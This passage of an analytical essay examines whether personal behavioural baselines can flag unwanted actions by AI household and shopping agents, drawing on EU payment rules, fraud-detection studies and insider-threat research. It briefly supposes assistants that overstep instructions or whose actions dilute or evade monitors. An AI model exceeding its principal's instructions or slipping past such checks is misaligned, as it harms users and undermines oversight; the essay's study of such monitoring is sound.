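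Banks could use these data only as needed for monitoring. They would have to delete them within five years after the customer leaves, but each bank could choose how long a period of past behavior its baseline covers. Banks would also have to share some data about suspected fraud, but not data about the customer's typical behavior.

Article 65, which governs stopping a payment, treats unusual behavior more cautiously. A bank must normally carry out a payment that its customer has authorized under their contract, but it must suspend the payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. An unusual order would not by itself be such a reason. Article 69 repeats this for the payee's bank when it considers sending money back.

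So a bank could ask for a fingerprint because a €900 payment was far from the customer's norm. But to hold up the payment on suspicion of fraud, it would need further evidence, such as a report from another bank that the payee's account had received stolen money. The boiler repair shows why an inconvenience such as entering a code needs less evidence than a blocked payment. An assistant could likewise use its baseline to decide when to ask, but require other evidence before refusing an instruction from its principal.

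Once a bank has suspended a payment, it must make all reasonable efforts to reach the customer and must tell them enough to understand the risk. The bank then decides whether to pay. This procedure is more useful than only asking for approval, because a customer under a fraudster's influence will probably approve.

Instant transfers leave no time to contact the customer. The bank must report any refusal within ten seconds and has no duty to ask the customer first, so it decides on the information it already has. Most household tasks are less urgent, so an assistant that can't reach its principal about a new payee can usually wait until the evening.

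The losses from a wrong decision also fall largely on the bank. If the bank had good reason to suspect fraud and didn't suspend the payment, the customer would bear no loss unless they had acted fraudulently, and the burden of proof would be on the bank. Without similar liability, an assistant's maker would have less reason to set its threshold carefully, since it would get credit for the convenience while leaving the user to bear the losses from mistakes.

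### What shopping agents do to the baseline

EU law already covers payment initiation services, which send payment orders to a customer's bank at the customer's request, for instance from a shop's checkout page. Under Article 46 of the compromise text, the service must have the customer's consent, identify itself to the bank each time, and leave the amount and payee unchanged. The bank must treat the order as if it came directly from the customer. The bank generally can't restrict the service to payees on the customer's saved list, which would be close to a limit based on the customer's past behavior.

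These rules assume that a person has chosen the purchase and the service only passes it on. A shopping agent may also choose the product, shop, price and time. If it enters a stored card number at a shop's website, it may not be acting as a payment initiation service, and the bank may have no reliable way to tell that software made the purchase.

An agent's legitimate purchase could still trigger several of Article 18's warning signs, including unusual device information, an abnormal location and abnormal behavior. A person usually shops from the same phone, in the same few places and at certain hours. An agent may run on a server in another country, use a different browser and buy things at four in the morning.

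If the bank authenticates the customer for every such purchase, the customer gets a request on their phone each time the agent buys milk. If the bank instead learns to accept the agent's signals as normal, it loses information that helps it tell the customer from a thief, because those signals identify the software and not the person using it. Thousands of customers may use the same agent on the same servers, so a thief who uses that agent with a stolen card looks much like the customer's own assistant.

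Article 83's list of permitted data has no separate entry for whether a person or software placed the order. A bank might infer this from the device data, but an explicit label would be more reliable.

The agent's purchases also enter the customer's payment history, from which the bank builds its next baseline. Suppose the bank asks the customer about any order with a z-score above 3, and the customer's own online orders average €100, with a standard deviation of €30. A thief's order for €300 has a z-score of 6.7, so the bank asks. The customer then starts using an agent, whose orders average €220 with the same standard deviation. Once half of the orders in the record are the agent's, the combined average is €160 and the standard deviation is about €67. The thief's order now has a z-score of 2.1, and the bank approves it without asking the customer.

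The baseline became less sensitive without any attack on the record, because it treated two shoppers as one. The same may happen with payees. An agent that always looks for the lowest price may use a new shop every week, and after a few months the record will make it look as if the customer often pays strangers.

Separate baselines for the customer and the agent would solve part of the problem. Compared with the customer's own orders, the thief's €300 purchase would again have a z-score of 6.7. But if the thief had taken control of the agent, the bank would need to compare the purchase with the agent's past orders, which gives a score of only 2.7. And as the agent takes over more of the shopping, the customer's own baseline rests on fewer and older purchases.

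### Signed purchase mandates

The main alternative to this method is for people to state in advance what the agent may buy. They can do this with a signed purchase mandate, a digital document that sets limits such as the product type, maximum price, permitted shops and expiry date. The customer authenticates once and signs the document with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that key and that nobody has changed the terms since.

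Suppose a customer signs a mandate for one pair of running shoes, costing at most €120, from any of three shops, by Friday. The agent finds a pair for €105 and presents the mandate with its order. The shop or bank checks the signature, compares the order with each limit, and confirms that nobody has used the mandate before. If everything fits, the payment can go ahead, even if the customer has never bought running shoes. At €125 the agent must come back and ask, whatever the customer has bought before.

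The compromise text has something similar for regular bank transfers. Under Article 85a, a bank could make repeated transfers at the payee's request without authenticating the payer each time, if four conditions hold:

- The payee has asked the bank for the transfer.
- The payer and payee have agreed how often payments occur and how much they are, including when the amount may change.
- The payer has agreed to let the bank pay on those terms, and authenticated when setting up the arrangement.
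- The payer needs to do nothing further to start each transfer.

A tenant could authorize rent payments this way, including next year's increase. The bank's permission would come from the agreement, so it would exist from the first month, before the tenant had ever paid this landlord, and a year of payments would not change its scope. A system that treats history as consent would instead have no authority at first and possibly too much later.

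A signed mandate gives limited protection. The signature shows which key approved the terms, but not whether the person understood them. A fraudster who can talk someone into making a payment can presumably talk them into signing a mandate. A hijacked agent could spend up to the limit on poor-quality shoes from one of the three permitted shops. If a mandate allows repeated purchases, it needs a cap on the total as well as on each purchase.

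People also have to foresee what they will need. A mandate for "groceries up to €80 a week" is easy to write and would cover the household's €60 order. One for "home repairs up to €1,000" would have covered the boiler, but few people would think to sign it while the heating worked. They could sign broader mandates, but a mandate for "anything useful up to €1,000" limits little except the price.

Mandates and baselines can work together. The mandate sets what the agent may do, and the baseline prompts a question when a purchase within those limits is unusual. The new regulation combines the two for ordinary payments. The Portugal Brief explains that customers could cap their spending per transaction or per period for each payment method, and the bank couldn't change those caps on its own. The bank couldn't infer that a customer wanted a higher limit from their past spending, no matter how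 regular it became.

If the customer raised a limit by app or phone, the change would take effect only after a delay, four hours by default, so that a fraudster who had talked them into it couldn't empty the account at once. The customer could shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change would also be subject to the delay. For example, a customer with a €500 limit might have to wait four hours to pay a plumber more than that for an urgent boiler repair.

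## Card and telephone fraud detection: how well personal spending profiles work

Article 18 requires banks to look for abnormal spending but leaves them to decide how to recognize it. Phone companies and card issuers have worked on this problem for about thirty years, often by comparing a customer's current behavior with that customer's past behavior. Their results are good evidence of how much a personal baseline can detect, although they look for thieves rather than assistants that do more than they were asked.

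### Profiles of mobile phone customers

In the 1990s, American mobile phones broadcast their account numbers unencrypted. A thief could pick up the numbers with fairly cheap equipment, program them into another phone and make calls at the customer's expense. The customer kept using the original phone, so the account's records included both people's calls.

Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, used four months of call records from the New York area to build DC-1, a system for telling a thief's calls from the customer's. A call from Brooklyn is ordinary for a customer who lives there but strange for one who lives in Boston. DC-1 therefore searched each account's records separately for rules that identified the thief's calls, such as a rule that calls made at night from the Bronx are probably fraudulent. From 3,630 such rules, it kept 99 that together covered the accounts.

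It then measured each customer's habits against those rules over 30 days known to be free of fraud. If a customer averaged five minutes of night calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes, a night with 15 minutes scored (15 − 5) / 2 = 5. For someone who often called from the Bronx at night, the same 15 minutes might score zero. The final detector combined 11 of these measures.

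DC-1 therefore ignored most unusual behavior and reacted only to the kinds of change that had accompanied theft on other accounts. It could learn these because customers had already disputed the thieves' calls. A household assistant would start with no comparable record of actions its user had objected to.

Fawcett and Provost put the cost of a false alarm at $5, for a fraud analyst's time, and the cost of missed fraud at 40 cents per minute of stolen calls. They tested each detector on 5,000 days of account activity, a fifth of which contained fraud.

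| Detector | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm every day | 20% | $20,000 |
| Never raise an alarm | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls or impossibly fast travel | 82% | $17,578 |
| Jump in the customer's total usage | 85% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen existing methods combined | 88% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 91% | $5,403 |

Most of the savings came from a very simple profile. Watching for a jump in the customer's total usage cut costs by 62% compared with doing nothing, and DC-1 raised the savings to 70%. Checking for overlapping calls or impossible travel, which needs no profile, saved only 3%. These checks were usually right when they raised an alarm, but they missed most fraud.

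The study tends to overstate what an assistant could achieve, partly because fraud was so common in its data. When Fawcett and Provost varied the share of days with fraud from 25% to 1%, a detector tuned for 20% cost more than one retuned to each new level, and the gap grew as fraud became rarer. An assistant's maker would have the same problem after every improvement to the assistant, because mistakes would become rarer and the old threshold would produce more needless questions for each one it caught.

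DC-1 also judged each customer's calls a day at a time. Single calls varied so much, even for one customer, that Fawcett and Provost found no way to catch much fraud from them without an unacceptable number of false alarms. An assistant can't wait for the day's total, because it has to decide about each payment before making it.

### Comparing people with their peers

Personal spending profiles may flag many of a bank's customers in December for buying presents. In *Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand (2002) mention their own method for avoiding this, peer-group analysis. For each customer, it finds other people who used to behave similarly and checks whether that customer's behavior has since diverged from theirs.

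Suppose a woman normally spends €200 a week, with a standard deviation of €50, and spends €400 in the week before Christmas. Her z-score against her own past is 4. But if people with similar past spending averaged €380 that week, with a standard deviation of €60, her z-score against them is only 0.3. Comparison with peers can also flag someone whose spending hasn't changed. If she had spent her usual €200 that week, she would have been three standard deviations below her peers.

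Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, tested the method on about 4,000 credit card accounts. They described each account by its average payment, number of payments and spread across types of merchant. Accounts whose figures had moved together in the past became peers. Every night for a month, the system compared each active account's last seven days with those of its 100 closest active peers, using the Mahalanobis distance.

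About 6% of the accounts suffered fraud that month. Grouping similar people helped the method find some frauds that did not stand out from the population as a whole. But Weston and colleagues chose accounts with more than 80 transactions, and note that some accounts have no peers that follow them closely. Fraud on the peers' own accounts also distorts the comparison, so they dropped the quarter of each group that had strayed furthest from its own peers.

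### What a cardholder's own history adds

While DC-1 relied on a few averages and newer systems analyze the sequence of a customer's payments directly, the reasoning has changed little. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the main sign of a fraudulent payment is that it doesn't fit the customer's habits.

Some systems also model fraud. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) uses hidden Markov models, which estimate how probable a sequence of events is. It trains some on genuine payments and others on histories that include fraud, and it looks at both the cardholder's and the merchant's side. Comparing the two kinds of model helps with payments that are rare but innocent. Suppose the €900 boiler repair has a probability of 0.001 under the model of genuine spending and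 0.0001 under the model of fraud. The payment looks suspicious against a baseline of normal behavior alone, but it is ten times as probable under the genuine model as under the fraud model.

The most direct measurement of how much payment history helps detect fraud comes from the payments company Ant International. In *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a model with about 7 billion parameters that combines payment histories, details of the current payment, and links between users. They removed each kind of information in turn and measured how much fraud was among the 0.5% of payments the model rated riskiest. They also report average precision, which is higher when the model ranks fraudulent payments nearer the top.

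| Information used | Average precision | Fraud found in riskiest 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 3.89% | 10.08% |
| No links between users | 2.94% | 5.53% |
| No payment histories | 1.06% | 1.79% |
| Payment histories only | 2.46% | 4.25% |
| Payment details only | 0.81% | 0.33% |

Choosing payments at random would find 0.5% of the fraud, and using the payment details alone did no better. Adding histories to the other two kinds of information increased the fraud found more than fivefold, though results varied considerably between runs.

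Only part of that gain comes from knowing the cardholder's habits. The histories cover the user, the card and the device, and a phone that has tried several cards in an hour is suspicious whoever owns it. The rise from 4.25% to 10.08% also shows how much more useful a history is when combined with other information.

Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, found the same at the digital bank Revolut. Compared with a model built specially for the task, their largest model raised the hit rate, the share of fraud caught, by 64.7% and precision, the share of flagged cases that were fraudulent, by 16.7%. These increases are relative, so if the earlier model caught 30% of fraud, the new one would catch 49%. In a smaller version, adding background facts such as the customer's plan, region and balance to the record of events raised the hit rate by 85.6%. An assistant that knew only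 what its principal had done would lack this kind of information.

*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visa model and used about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders. It reports that, in offline tests, the model detected abnormal behavior 111% better than Visa's deployed system, on an undisclosed in-house scale. When the model predicted each cardholder's next purchase, its best guess was right 14% of the time for the merchant and 43% of the time for the type of merchant.

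Although 14% is impressive with more than 100 million merchants to choose from, most people's next purchase was not the one their history made most likely. A baseline therefore has to accept a wide range of purchases as normal, and an assistant's mistake can easily fall within it.

### The cost of stopping a legitimate payment

Ant also tested its model on live payments between June and October 2026. For the first eight weeks, the new model and two older ones scored payments without stopping any, and the company later checked which were fraudulent. The 0.5% of payments that the new model rated riskiest contained 29.79% of the fraud, compared with 7.39% for one of the older models.

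Even the better model would stop mostly legitimate payments. Bolton and Hand quote an industry estimate that one card payment in 1,200 is fraudulent. At that rate, 1.2 million payments would include 1,000 frauds. The model would flag 6,000 payments, of which 298 would be fraudulent and 5,702 legitimate.

For the next ten weeks, Ant used the scores to decide which payments to stop. Chargebacks, the refunds that cardholders get by disputing a payment, were 28% lower as a share of sales than under the same older model, or 26% lower after adjusting for the dates of the payments. This comparison isolates the model's effect better than the company's headline figure, a 37.88% lower loss rate, which pools several businesses.

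A legitimate payment that the system stops never becomes a chargeback, so it affects the chargeback rate only by slightly reducing sales. The customer may try again, use another card or give up, and a company that counts only fraud losses won't know which. Fawcett and Provost's $5 also leaves out the customer's annoyance, since it covers only the analyst's time. They note that a detector based on high usage tends to annoy the phone company's best customers. Bolton and Hand add that suggesting to innocent people that they may be suspects damages the relationship.

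Stopping payments also hides the system's mistakes, because nobody learns whether the cardholder would have disputed a payment that never went through. Ant avoided this by scoring payments for eight weeks without intervening. An assistant's maker could similarly run the baseline silently for a month and record which of the principal's own payments would have triggered a question.

These costs set a threshold for asking. If a missed mistake does harm M, a needless question does harm F, and p is the probability that the action is wrong, the assistant should ask when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is when p is above F / (F + M). In Fawcett and Provost's test, an undetected day of fraud cost about $18 on average, so an alarm was worthwhile if the chance of fraud was above 22%. If a false alarm cost $50 because some customers left, the threshold would be 73%.

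If a household values the attention taken by a needless question at €0.50, the assistant should ask about a €60 payment when the chance of wasting the whole amount is above 0.8%, and about a €900 payment when it is above 0.06%. This rule takes the size of the mistake into account, unlike the usual rules of thumb. But the assistant's maker needs records of past mistakes to turn a z-score into a probability that the action is wrong.

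### When habits change

An honest customer's spending can also start to look like fraud. A family that moves house buys from shops it has never used before. An illness brings pharmacy bills and taxi rides at odd hours, and a new baby can push up the grocery bill within a week.

When the lockdowns of 2020 closed shops, people who had always bought food in person began ordering it online. A profile built from their 2019 spending would have flagged much of this as suspicious. Peer-group analysis should handle such a shock better, because the peers' habits changed too. It doesn't help when a couple's spending changes because they have a new baby, since their peers' spending mostly stays the same.

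Bolton and Hand describe updating the profile either at fixed times or continuously to keep up with changes in a customer's honest behavior. Burge and Shawe-Taylor, in *Detecting Cellular Fraud Using Adaptive Prototypes*, chose continuous updating for phone calls. Their system sorts calls by comparing them with a set of typical calls, which it keeps adjusting for seasonal and long-term trends.

The simplest method is a sliding window, which adds each new action to the record and drops the oldest. Suppose a household's weekly grocery order averages €58, with a standard deviation of €8, and rises to about €95 when a baby arrives. The assistant asks about any order more than 3 standard deviations above the window's average. With a 52-week window, the first three larger orders are 4.6, 3.8 and 3.3 standard deviations above it, so the assistant asks about each. The fourth is just under 3, so the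 assistant places it without asking.

Three questions are tolerable, but mixing small and large orders has also made the baseline less sensitive, as the shopping agent's purchases did. After six months, the assistant would let through any order up to €137. The limit was €82 before the baby and will be €119 once the window contains only the new orders.

With an eight-week window, the assistant asks only once, because a single €95 order changes the average and the spread so much. A wrong order would change them just as much. Annual payments also drop out of the window before they recur, so the assistant would ask about the insurance premium every time it came due.

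Down-weighting keeps all the old data but counts it less. If each week counts 5% less than the week after it, a payment loses half its weight in about 13 weeks and 93% in a year. An insurance premium paid a year ago still counts a little, but a thief's purchase last week counts about 14 times as much.

Revolut's model uses a window of recent events and a short list of older facts. Ostroukhov and colleagues trained it on 25 months of data because older events may reflect products and habits that no longer exist. For very active customers, the model reads only the latest 6,500 events. It also receives the dates of some first events, such as when the customer first added money to the account. An assistant could keep a similar list of annual bills, separate from its window.

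With change detection, the system looks for the point where behavior shifted and starts a new baseline there. One common method adds up small departures from the average. Suppose grocery orders rise from an average of €58 to €66. Each new order has a z-score of only 1, so no single order triggers a question. The system subtracts the old average and an allowance of €4 from each order and adds the result to a running total, which never falls below zero. Each €66 order adds €4, so if the threshold is €32, the total passes it at the ninth order.

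The assistant can then ask one question, such as whether the person meant to spend about €8 more a week. But a new baseline is unreliable for the first few weeks because it has very little data. The total also doesn't show whether the cause is a growing child, an assistant that has started buying more expensive brands, or someone deliberately shifting the profile.

Whichever method a company uses, it must decide whether to add suspicious actions to the record. Bolton and Hand report a suggestion to leave out the most suspicious ones, so that a thief's purchases don't become part of the customer's profile. But in the baby example, the first €95 order would score 4.6 and be left out, so the average would remain €58 and the assistant would ask about every later order too.

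An unusual action should be added to the record once the customer has confirmed it, but fraud departments often have to wait for that confirmation. Fawcett and Provost waited two weeks before collecting their data so that customers had time to report fraud. The reports were also imprecise, because the customer and the company usually agreed on a range of dates instead of going through each call. In Ant's trial, Han and colleagues counted losses recorded up to 25 October for payments made up to 14 October, which left only 11 days for disputes about the latest payments. The same cutoff applied to all three models, so the comparison between them is probably fair, but total losses may rise as later reports come in.

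Late fraud reports make changing habits harder to handle, because the most reliable labels are for the oldest behavior. Until reports arrive, later purchases can help show whether a payment was legitimate. The model in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* uses what the cardholder did both before and after a payment to assess it. A van rental in a distant city looks odd on the day, but less so after three weeks of ordinary grocery shopping there. Those purchases can help correct the record, but they come too late to help decide whether to approve the rental.

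An assistant has an advantage here because the principal's answer to a question labels the action at once. It gets no such immediate label for actions it didn't ask about.

### Scams in which the account holder makes the payment

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal persuades the account holder to send the money. European authorities found that this manipulation of payers was growing, and checking the customer's identity doesn't prevent it.

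A baseline can do little in the boiler repair example. Suppose the plumber has finished the work, and a criminal who has been reading the plumber's email sends the customer a copy of the invoice with different bank details. The customer pays €900 to an account they have never paid before. They would have done the same with the genuine invoice, at the same hour and from the same phone. Both payments get the same score, so no threshold can stop the scam without also stopping the plumber's payment.

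A baseline can still show that a payment is large and the payee new, which may justify warning the customer. It helps less with scams that involve several payments, such as fake investments. After the first transfer, the criminal's account is a familiar payee, and each later transfer makes the next one look more normal.

Evidence about the recipient is more useful, because the criminal's account may have links to other victims or to known fraud that don't appear in the customer's own history. Bolton and Hand describe how investigators trace such links between accounts. Using links between users also improved detection in Ant's tests.

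Asking the customer helps less if the criminal has already deceived them, because a customer who believes the false invoice will probably approve it. If the invoice goes straight to the assistant, the customer hasn't been deceived and may know that the plumber has already been paid, or can phone the plumber to check the account number. When asking, the assistant should say that the bank details are new, because a request that only mentions €900 for the boiler would leave out the one suspicious fact.

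Fraud detection mostly tries to establish who is acting. If the cardholder confirms that they made a payment, the bank can usually close the case. With an assistant, everyone may know who acted but disagree about whether the principal wanted the action. An assistant that books someone's usual hotel for the wrong weekend has used the right card, a familiar merchant and a normal price. A thief would be easier to catch, because thieves have habits of their own, which DC-1 could learn from the calls that customers disputed.

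The hit rates of fraud systems are therefore a poor predictor of how many unwanted actions an assistant's baseline would catch. To measure this, a developer would need examples of actions that principals didn't want. Cancelled bookings, returned goods and restored files could provide the first examples, although people also cancel things they wanted at the time.

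## User behavior analytics: telling people apart by their computer use

Workplace computer networks record who logged in, when, and what they did, much as a bank records transactions. User behavior analytics software searches these records for activity that is unusual for the account's owner. Like card fraud detection, it looks for thieves using someone else's account, but it also looks for employees misusing their own. These employees are a closer match for an assistant that exceeds its instructions.

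In 1987, Dorothy Denning turned James P. Anderson's 1980 suggestion into a general design. In Denning's model, the computer logs each action with its user, target and time. The system keeps statistical profiles of each user's activity and reports departures from them. To detect them, it might use z-scores or estimate how likely one event is to follow another. The design was attractive because nobody had to know in advance how an attack would work.

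### An experiment with fifty users

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, tested whether such profiles can be used to detect a masquerader, someone who uses another person's account. They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users of Unix, an operating system that can be controlled by typing commands. They randomly chose 50 users as victims and used the others as masqueraders.

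Each victim's first 5,000 commands trained the detectors. The researchers divided the rest into 100 blocks of 100 commands and inserted whole blocks of masqueraders' commands. At each block, a new masquerader had a 1% chance of appearing, and one already present had an 80% chance of staying for the next block. This produced 40 incidents, which made up 4.74% of the data. The analysts didn't know where the incidents were, or that 21 of the victims had none.

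The simplest of the six methods, called uniqueness, looks for commands that are new to the victim and rare among everyone else. Its score for a block is

x = (1/n) Σ Wₖ (1 − Uₖ/U) nₖ

Here n is the number of commands in the block, nₖ is how often command k appears in it, and Uₖ is how many of the U users had used k during training. The weight Wₖ is 1 if the victim had never used the command. Otherwise it is negative, and its magnitude grows with the victim's share of the command's use.

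With 50 users and 100 commands in a block, each use of a command that only one other person had used adds 0.0098. The alarm threshold was 0.2319, so it would take at least 24 such uses to raise an alarm. A command that all 50 people had used adds nothing, so this method can't detect a masquerader who sticks to common commands.

The other methods look at order as well as frequency, or at how well a new block compresses when added to the victim's old commands (a more familiar block adds fewer bytes). The last two rows of the table are later results on the same data, from *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research* by Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo.

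| Method | Masquerade blocks caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| Bayes one-step Markov (which command follows which) | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov (longer sequences) | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Compression | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Sequence-Match (similarity to past runs of ten commands) | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| IPAM (predicts the next command) | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Naive Bayes, with updating | 61.5% | 1.3% |
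| Naive Bayes combined with EM | 75.0% | 1.3% |

The researchers aimed for a false alarm rate of 1% with the first four methods, but all four missed it, and the worst had a rate of almost 7%. A company that sets an assistant's threshold from last year's records should expect to miss its target rate too.

Detection was also slow. With the false alarm rate fixed at 1%, most methods caught 15% to 30% of the intrusions after the first block and 40% to 50% after about ten blocks, or 1,000 commands. That may be fast enough to catch an intruder who returns every night, but an assistant can delete a folder with one command.

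Different methods tended to raise false alarms about different users, but they found the same masqueraders at about the same time. Requiring two methods to agree might therefore remove many false alarms while missing few additional intrusions.

One incident shows why the order of commands can matter. For about 700 commands, somebody on user 9's account kept repeating three commands that user 9 had often used, but never in that sequence. The methods that track sequences flagged this. The uniqueness and compression methods rated the same blocks as safer than usual, because every command was familiar and the work was repetitive.

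Updating the profiles helped some methods and harmed others. The compression method added only data that had raised no alarm, which is close to the advice that Bolton and Hand report for card fraud. But this excluded the user's own most unusual behavior, so the profile became less varied than the user's actual behavior. The threshold fell as a result, and ordinary variation eventually set off alarms.

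### From percentages to alarms per week

The false alarm rates are per block of 100 commands, and people enter 100 commands at very different speeds. Some of the users typed 15,000 commands in a few days, while others took months.

| Time to type 15,000 commands | Blocks per week | False alarms per week at 1.3% | At 6.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 11.5 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| One week | 150 | 2 | 10 |

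At the lower rate, the slow user gets a false alarm about every seven weeks. A company with 1,000 such employees would get 150 alarms a week, nearly all about innocent people if masqueraders are rare. Schonlau and colleagues noticed that false alarms often came in long runs, probably because someone who starts a new project behaves unusually for a while. An assistant with the same weakness would be quiet for weeks and then interrupt its user repeatedly during an unusual week, such as when they move house.

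### Why some people are easy to imitate

Maxion and Townsend's 2002 reanalysis used a naive Bayes classifier with updating, which caught 56% more masquerade blocks than uniqueness did at about the same false alarm rate. For each command in a block, the classifier calculates how many times more often the victim uses that command than other people do, then multiplies these ratios together. If a command makes up 5% of the victim's past work and 1% of everyone else's, each use of it multiplies the odds that the victim is at the keyboard by five.

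The two researchers then studied the errors to learn why some victims were more vulnerable than others and some masqueraders more successful. The difference comes partly from how the method calculates probabilities. If a person uses a wide range of commands, the method assigns a reasonable probability to almost anything a colleague might type in their place, so the colleague blends in, while someone who repeats the same dozen commands all day is much harder to imitate.

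A masquerader with private tools can also look like the account's owner because nobody has used those commands before, a problem Killourhy and Maxion investigated in a follow-up. If a classifier gave an unseen command a probability of zero, that zero would override all the other evidence, so the classifier instead counts the command as having occurred a small fraction of a time, say 0.01. The owner's model rests on 5,000 commands, so it gives the unseen command a probability of about 0.01/5,000. The model of the 49 other users rests on 245,000 commands, so it gives about 0.01/245,000. The command therefore looks 49 times as likely to come from the owner, and three such commands multiply the odds by more than 100,000.

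A household assistant that compared what its user does with what people in general do could make the same mistake. The first time it tried an action absent from both records, the lack of data could count in the action's favor.

### Another employee is not an attack

The masqueraders in this experiment were ordinary people doing their own work. Schonlau and colleagues chose this setup because they considered it a worst case, since a real intruder would probably behave more strangely than a colleague, and because it saved them from guessing what attackers do. But it means the experiment measured only how well a detector can tell two people apart. None of the inserted blocks did any harm, so the 61.5% is not the share of harmful actions that a baseline would catch. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* describes much of this research as author identification.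 Ben Salem and colleagues conclude that the data can't be used to measure accuracy against attacks at all.

The record also lacked the details that make a command harmful. To protect the users' privacy, the researchers kept the name of each command but dropped what followed it. For example, the command "chmod" changes who may open a file. It can let every user of the system read, change and run the file, or it can lock the file, but the data show only "chmod" in both cases. For an assistant, the equivalent would be a log that shows "sent email" without the recipient or the attachment.

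Ben Salem and colleagues distinguish masqueraders from traitors, who misuse access their employer gave them, and this difference matters more for the proposal. A masquerader doesn't know the victim's habits, and, as the researchers observe, behavior is hard to steal. A traitor uses the right password and may do everything in the usual way, so a behavior profile may reveal little. The researchers judge command records well suited to detecting masqueraders but poorly, or at best moderately, suited to detecting traitors, though no formal study had tested this.

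An assistant that oversteps has no bad intentions, but like the traitor, it has genuine access and knows its principal's routines. *Leveraging large language models for SQL behavior-based database intrusion detection* (2025) notes that when an account is stolen, a masquerader from inside the organization can mimic a colleague more easily than an outsider can. An assistant that has read ten years of its principal's email knows far more about that person than a colleague would.

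### Unusual and malicious are different things

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the general objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on detecting attacks in network traffic. They argued that machine learning works best at recognizing things similar to examples it has seen, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspect. Real networks are so varied that harmless new activity appears all the time. An alarm then indicates that something is new, and a human still has to work out whether it is bad, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap.

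The household's boiler repair was unusual but harmless, while the email to the accountant was harmful even though it wasn't unusual. Often the same unusual event could be harmful or harmless. A call center employee who opens twice as many customer records as usual may be stealing data to sell, or covering for a sick colleague.

One response is to profile behavior more closely tied to bad intent. Intruders on a stranger's computer don't know where anything is, so they have to search. Ben Salem and colleagues suggested that heavy searching, or searching in odd places, might reveal intent better than a list of commands. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* tests this idea on Windows computers, using newly collected data on masqueraders. The detector caught all of them with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. This is far better than the Unix results, but the method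 relies on intruders not knowing where files are, and an assistant with an index of its user's files doesn't need to search around for them.

Schonlau and colleagues replied instead that they had never meant their methods to work alone. They proposed combining them with rules that recognize known attacks and with other evidence, such as typing rhythm. In such a system, the baseline is one piece of evidence, and something else has to establish harm.

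Decoys don't require a baseline of a user's normal behavior. A company can plant a honeytoken, such as a fake list of passwords, that no employee has a legitimate reason to open. Opening it is suspicious even for someone who opens files all day. The decoy fails if an insider recognizes it or never comes across it, and a convincing fake may confuse honest staff. It would suit a narrow assistant better than one that reads every file in a folder to answer a question, since the latter would open the decoy as part of its normal work.

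False alarms are also less of a problem for the proposal, because an unusual action leads the agent to ask its principal a question rather than accuse anyone. This doesn't help with harmful actions that look normal.

### What real organizations have found

Results from Windows computers are broadly similar to those from Unix. *Windows NT one-class masquerade detection* reports a hit rate of 63% with a false alarm rate of about 3.7% when the system trained on other people's sessions as well as the user's own. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) describes a Windows 2000 study in which the better of two methods detected 95% of intrusions with less than one false alarm per computer per day. Even at that rate, a company with 1,000 computers could receive several hundred false alarms a day.

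Maloof and Stephens's ELICIT system, built to find employees looking at information they didn't need, came closer to real working conditions. According to Ben Salem and colleagues, it used more than 13 months of traffic from a company's internal network. It combined 76 detectors into one threat score per employee, and took account of each person's past activity, colleagues and projects. However, the attacks were exercises that each lasted less than a day, whereas real spies may work for years. Much of the work was identifying who had done what. At first 83% of events had no identified user, and 28.6% remained unattributed after further analysis. Attribution will be harder still where an assistant works under its user's login.

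Records of actual cases offer little support for automated detection. A 2004 study of insider crime in banking and finance, summarized by Ben Salem and colleagues, found that most incidents took little technical skill and happened on the job. People outside the security team usually discovered them, using manual procedures. The study predates modern products, so it can't show what those would catch.

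Because companies rarely release such data, many researchers use artificial logs from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University. One widely used release simulates about 17 months of activity by 1,000 employees, 70 of whom are malicious. The logs cover logins, email, web browsing, files and removable drives, which makes them much richer than a list of Unix commands. They also contain deliberate wrongdoing, which the Schonlau data lack.

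In the CERT scenarios, wrongdoing comes with a change of habit, which gives detectors that look for such changes a built-in advantage. In one scenario, an employee who has never worked after hours or used a removable drive starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company. In another, an employee who is looking for a new job copies data to a thumb drive much more often than before. A high score on the CERT data shows that a method can find this kind of insider among simulated colleagues, but it doesn't show how many real insiders change their habits.

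Newer methods have not removed the underlying problem. According to the 2025 database paper, deep learning has brought large gains in masquerade detection but is poorly suited to finding data leaks and sabotage. To measure how useful these products are, an outside researcher would have to follow one for a year at a working company and count its alarms, how many of them were real incidents, and how many incidents it missed. Few such results have been published. Vendors know how many alarms their software raises, but their figures leave out incidents that nobody discovered.

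### Profiling an AI agent

Security researchers applied these statistics to software long before AI assistants existed. *Detecting Unusual Program Behavior Using the Statistical Component* (Anderson, Lunt and colleagues, 1995) used the statistical part of NIDES, an intrusion detection system from the research institute SRI, to look for programs behaving abnormally.

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for applying behavior analytics to AI agents. It is a single-author Internet-Draft, a working paper in the format used by the body that writes internet standards. The draft has no official standing and was due to expire on 17 October 2026. It gives no detection or false alarm rates.

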